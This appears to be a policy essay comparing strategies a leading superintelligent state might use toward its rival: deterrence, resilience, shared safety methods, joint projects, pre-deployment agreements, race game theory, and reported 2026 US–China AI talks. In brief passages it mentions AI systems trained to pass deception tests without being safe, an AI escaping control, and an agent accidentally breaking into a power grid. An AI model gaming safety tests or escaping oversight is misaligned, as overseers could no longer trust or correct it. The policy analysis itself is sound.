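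| Resilient Equilibrium | Attacks on the rival's AI programme | Very little | Spying and tracing attacks | Retaliation |
| AGI Rideout | Money for defences | Nothing | There is no promise to break | The leader relies on its defences |
| Deterrence | Attempts to disarm the rival | That its forces would survive an attack | Watching for new weapons | An arms build-up |
| Shared safety methods | Exclusive knowledge | Its test results | Joint tests | Sharing stops |
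| Shared benefits | Wealth and influence | Proof that it keeps the agreed limits | Inspections | The benefits stop |
| Joint project | Sole control | Its chips, researchers and other AI projects | Looking for missing chips and staff | Expulsion |
| Agreement before deployment | Free use of its own system | Large training runs and their purpose | Inspectors, monitoring devices and whistleblowers | Agreed penalties, or a return to threats |

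### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes what he calls "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. It has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new abilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate others.
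2. Each learns as much as it can about the other's progress, and about who is responsible when an AI causes harm.
3. Each keeps investing in AI, and in putting it to use, so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
4. Each makes its society harder to damage, by dispersing and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity, and training people to carry on when systems fail.

Mazarr considers the fourth element the most important. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation, and MAIM reverses this by making first strikes part of the system. He wants each country to have so many ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The promise not to attack would then matter less, because no country would expect to gain by breaking it.

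His proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and in some fields long before others. He expects biology and strategic decision-making, for example, to be too complex for even a very intelligent AI to bring quick gains. He admits that a single profound threshold could change the calculation. Even a leader that already has superintelligence may not have crossed such a threshold, because its system could still be slow to produce anything of military use.

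Two of the elements also conflict. If both countries hide and disperse their data centres, each will know less about what the other is doing. And if each must avoid falling behind, the leader will find it hard to pause for safety tests when its rival is two months behind.

### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can survive it and still retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to AI. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

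The main advantage of this strategy is that the leader can begin it without the rival's permission. It also easily passes the test of reversal, since the United States could follow the same strategy if China were ahead.

Protection may also have economic benefits. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one in a world where AI accidents are normal. Suppose two economies of equal size would each grow by 3% a year, but accidents cut one's growth to 2%. After 20 years, the more resilient economy would be about 22% larger than the other. The rival can invest in resilience too, and if both do, both will be safer.

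A leader that relied on defence would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet. Some defences, especially those against missiles, would also make the rival fear a first strike.

### Deterrence between two superintelligent states

Two superintelligent states could deter each other much as nuclear powers do now, if each could still retaliate after the worst attack the other could make. Suppose the rival has 200 missile launchers and thinks it needs 20 to survive an attack. If the leader can destroy 90% of them, 20 survive and the rival has enough. If the leader's AI raises that to 99%, only two survive, and the rival would need 2,000 launchers to keep 20. Otherwise it would have to hide its existing launchers much better or plan to fire them sooner.

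A leader that wants stable deterrence therefore has to avoid looking for ways to disarm its rival. That is a lot to ask, because the same research might save the leader's own cities in a war. The restraint is also hard to verify, because software that finds submarines may look much like software that maps the seabed, and inspectors can't count software as they count missiles. The rival's best protection is to keep improving its own forces, and the leader would have to tolerate this.

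Deterrence works badly if nobody can tell who launched an attack, and it does little about an AI that has escaped control. A threat to bomb the rival's cities may make its government more careful beforehand, but it won't help that government regain control of the AI.

### Sharing safety methods and benefits

The leader can share some safety methods without giving away much else. A rival would probably learn less about building a stronger AI from a test that reveals whether an AI deceives its operators than from a full training method. But the leader would need to see the results, and preferably watch the tests, because the rival could train its system to pass them without making it safe. If the rival cheated, the leader could withhold later improvements but couldn't take back what it had already shared. That loss would be limited, because a rival that secretly used a working safety method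 would still be doing what the leader wanted.

The leader could also offer medicines, cheap energy or part of the income from its AI in return for limits on the rival's programme. The commitment problem affects the leader's promises as well as the rival's, because the rival has to believe that the leader will keep its side of the deal when it is even further ahead. The leader could make its promise more believable by building drug factories and power stations on the rival's territory, since it couldn't easily take them back. It could cut off access to an AI over the internet in seconds, so offering that access would do little to earn trust, but withdrawing it would be a good way to punish cheating. A sensible offer might therefore include both the infrastructure and the AI access.

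An American who thinks China should accept such an offer might consider the reverse, in which the United States limits its own AI and receives Chinese medicines while China keeps the only superintelligence. Many Americans would probably refuse unless China also accepted limits.

### A joint project

*towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends steering AI development toward a shared programme under verifiable, multilateral oversight. Countries would get there through achievable but increasingly demanding milestones, until no rational government found secret development attractive.

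Rival states have worked together on expensive scientific projects. The United States, China and Russia are all members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. A joint AI project would similarly let each country's scientists see the work from inside, which is far better than spying on it. But superintelligence might let one member overpower the others, which a successful fusion reactor wouldn't do.

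A leader that already has superintelligence would give up much more by joining a joint project than a state that is still trying to build it. The leader might keep its existing system and invite the rival to help develop the next one. The rival would then have to wait for an equal share, and a similar wait was part of the trouble with the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

The members would also have to decide where to put the computers, since the host country could seize them. They could place half in each country and design the system to run only when both governments gave permission, like a lock on a nuclear weapon that needs two people to open it. Either government could then block the system's use in an emergency.

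A country that cheated would probably run a secret national project alongside the joint one. Inspectors could look for missing chips and absent researchers. But expulsion would be a weak punishment, because the country would keep everything its scientists had learned. The joint project would discourage cheating best if it had so many chips and good researchers that a secret project had little hope of overtaking it.

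### An agreement before deployment

The leader and its rival could instead keep separate projects and agree in advance on when and how either may put superintelligence to wide use. They would promise not to deploy a system until they had shown that it was aligned, and they would also agree on the system's purpose.

"Deployment" would have to include acting on the AI's advice. Otherwise a government could ask its superintelligence for a war plan, carry out the plan, and claim it had never deployed anything. The term would also have to include starting a training run likely to produce a superintelligence, because the run itself might be dangerous.

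Both governments have an interest in the promise about alignment, although nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligence is aligned. They would find it harder to agree on how superintelligence may be used. They should easily accept cancer research, but neither could accept the other using superintelligence to spread its ideology. Physics research might produce cheap energy or a new weapon. Even preventing global catastrophes could be controversial if it meant spying on people in other countries.

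A leader that already had a superintelligence would have to limit its use of the system during talks with the rival. This would give the rival a reason to stall, since a six-month lead would be gone after six months of negotiations. The leader should therefore ask the rival to pause its most advanced training during the talks as well.

Inspectors could count chips, compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work, and require notice of large training runs. They could check whether the training data included material such as thousands of simulated wars. Devices attached to the chips might stop any run that lacked both governments' approval. Governments would also need to protect whistleblowers. The West learned the scale of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from scientists who defected.

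How well the agreement worked would depend partly on how long cheating took. Suppose inspectors have a 15% chance of discovering a secret project in any month. They would have an 86% chance of finding one that takes a year, but only a 39% chance if better algorithms cut the time to three months. The agreement would therefore have to become stricter as AI improved. Governments should also agree in advance how to punish cheating, perhaps by shutting down the data centre and then withdrawing shared benefits, so that they don't have to improvise during a crisis.

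### When is restraint stable?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show when two states would hold back. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between developing AGI at a normal pace and sacrificing safety to go faster. Exactly one will reach AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as accidents, misuse and war.

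Suppose the other state is careful. A state that accelerates then gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate even though both would do better by being careful. If c is larger, neither has a reason to break away once both are careful. But a state that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, so each needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back.

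Let A be 100, B be 40, x be 30% and c be 10. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than the cost of 10. Both states therefore accelerate and can expect 60 each, when they could have expected 70 by both holding back. Suppose instead that the winner will hand over 10 to the loser, so that A is 90 and B is 50. The gain falls to 8, which is less than the cost, so restraint becomes stable. Sharing benefits can therefore help to prevent a race, as long as both states believe the winner will share them.

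Sharing safety methods can have the opposite effect in this model. If the methods make rapid development less dangerous and halve c to 5, each state again gains by accelerating, even with the shared benefits. Both then accelerate, and each can expect 65 instead of 70. A leader that shares safety methods should therefore also try to agree on limits.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which the states earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier if AGI is unlikely to come soon. In the first example, accelerating brings a net gain of 2 when AGI arrives. If the states stick to their first choice and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable when it earns a state at least about 0.22 more per round than breaking away would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 2 more. In another version, if either state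 breaks away, both accelerate for good. This threat can keep them careful, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

The model assumes that the two states are equally capable, know the same things and assess the risks in the same way. It also ends when somebody develops AGI, so it doesn't directly apply to a leader that already has superintelligence. That leader and its rival might face a similar choice over building something still more powerful, but they would no longer start with equal chances, so one might be more tempted to race than the other.

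In Philip Root's model for RAND, states are tempted to sabotage their rivals instead of accelerating. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse in his model, but it can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Root finds that cooperation may become possible when he adds to the model shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

Both models suggest that fear of a common danger can help rivals cooperate, so a leader that wants restraint has a reason to be open about its own accidents. But the models can't show whether the real danger is large enough, because nobody knows the true values of A, B and c.

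### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China began talking about AI well before either had a superintelligence. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (July 2026) described the coming meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

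President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new term for AI in general, so despite its name the dialogue is not specifically about systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese government announced the same arrangements a day later but called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

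On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

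The channel could be useful if one country's AI agent accidentally broke into the other's power grid. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A telephone call alone wouldn't settle this, because a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident. The caller would need to provide evidence, such as records of the agent's instructions.

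Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the United States had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. At the meeting, Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

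Bessent said after the talks that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI but no particular limits on military systems. The same article says Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the new understanding seems to cover more kinds of military action, but that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

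The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These talks might make a war by mistake less likely, but they don't limit either country's AI programme or let inspectors into its data centres. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes him more willing to talk. If so, a leading state may have its best chance to negotiate while it still feels secure, even though it will then feel the least need to.

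### Does this only postpone the confrontation?

The strongest objection to managing a rival is that it may only delay the confrontation until the leader has lost its advantage. Delaney points out that a state with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its rivals' AI programmes and build up economic, industrial and eventually military dominance. A leader that holds back gives up this opportunity, and the rival can accept whatever terms it is offered, then break them once it is just as strong.

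But an attack may only postpone the confrontation. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, while living with a superintelligent rival carries a 2% chance every year. Over 20 years, living with the rival brings a 33% chance of war, compared with 10% for a single attack that permanently stopped the rival. But if each attack delayed the rival by only two years, the leader would need ten of them, and the chance of war would be 65%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the objection depends on an attack being final. An attack is unlikely to be final against a rival with secure nuclear forces and many copies of its research.

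Time gained without fighting can also be worth more than time gained by fighting. The leader can use that time to repair its networks, stockpile vaccines and protect its ability to retaliate, and it would still have these defenses after the rival caught up. The leader may also learn that it misjudged the rival, as American officials misjudged China when they expected it to be exceptionally reckless once it had nuclear weapons.

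The leader might get an agreement that outlasts its lead if it asks for less. It should be wary of terms that the rival will want to escape as soon as it is strong enough. A permanent ban on Chinese superintelligence would probably last only as long as the United States could enforce it. A ban on using AI to design pathogens is more likely to last, because China would still benefit from it after catching up. The same is true of a reliable channel for communicating about incidents and of rules that keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

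The objection remains serious if the rival is openly aggressive, is likely to overtake the leader soon, and refuses any terms that both could keep as equals. Even then, the leader has to be able to stop the rival for good or use the delay to make itself safe.

A leader might try to manage its rival while preparing an attack in case that failed. The preparations could undermine this effort, because the rival would see them and start hiding its own work. The leader could reduce that danger by saying exactly what would make it attack, such as a decision to run a system that had failed safety tests both countries accepted. The rival could then avoid an attack without giving up superintelligence, and the leader would have to submit its own systems to the same tests.
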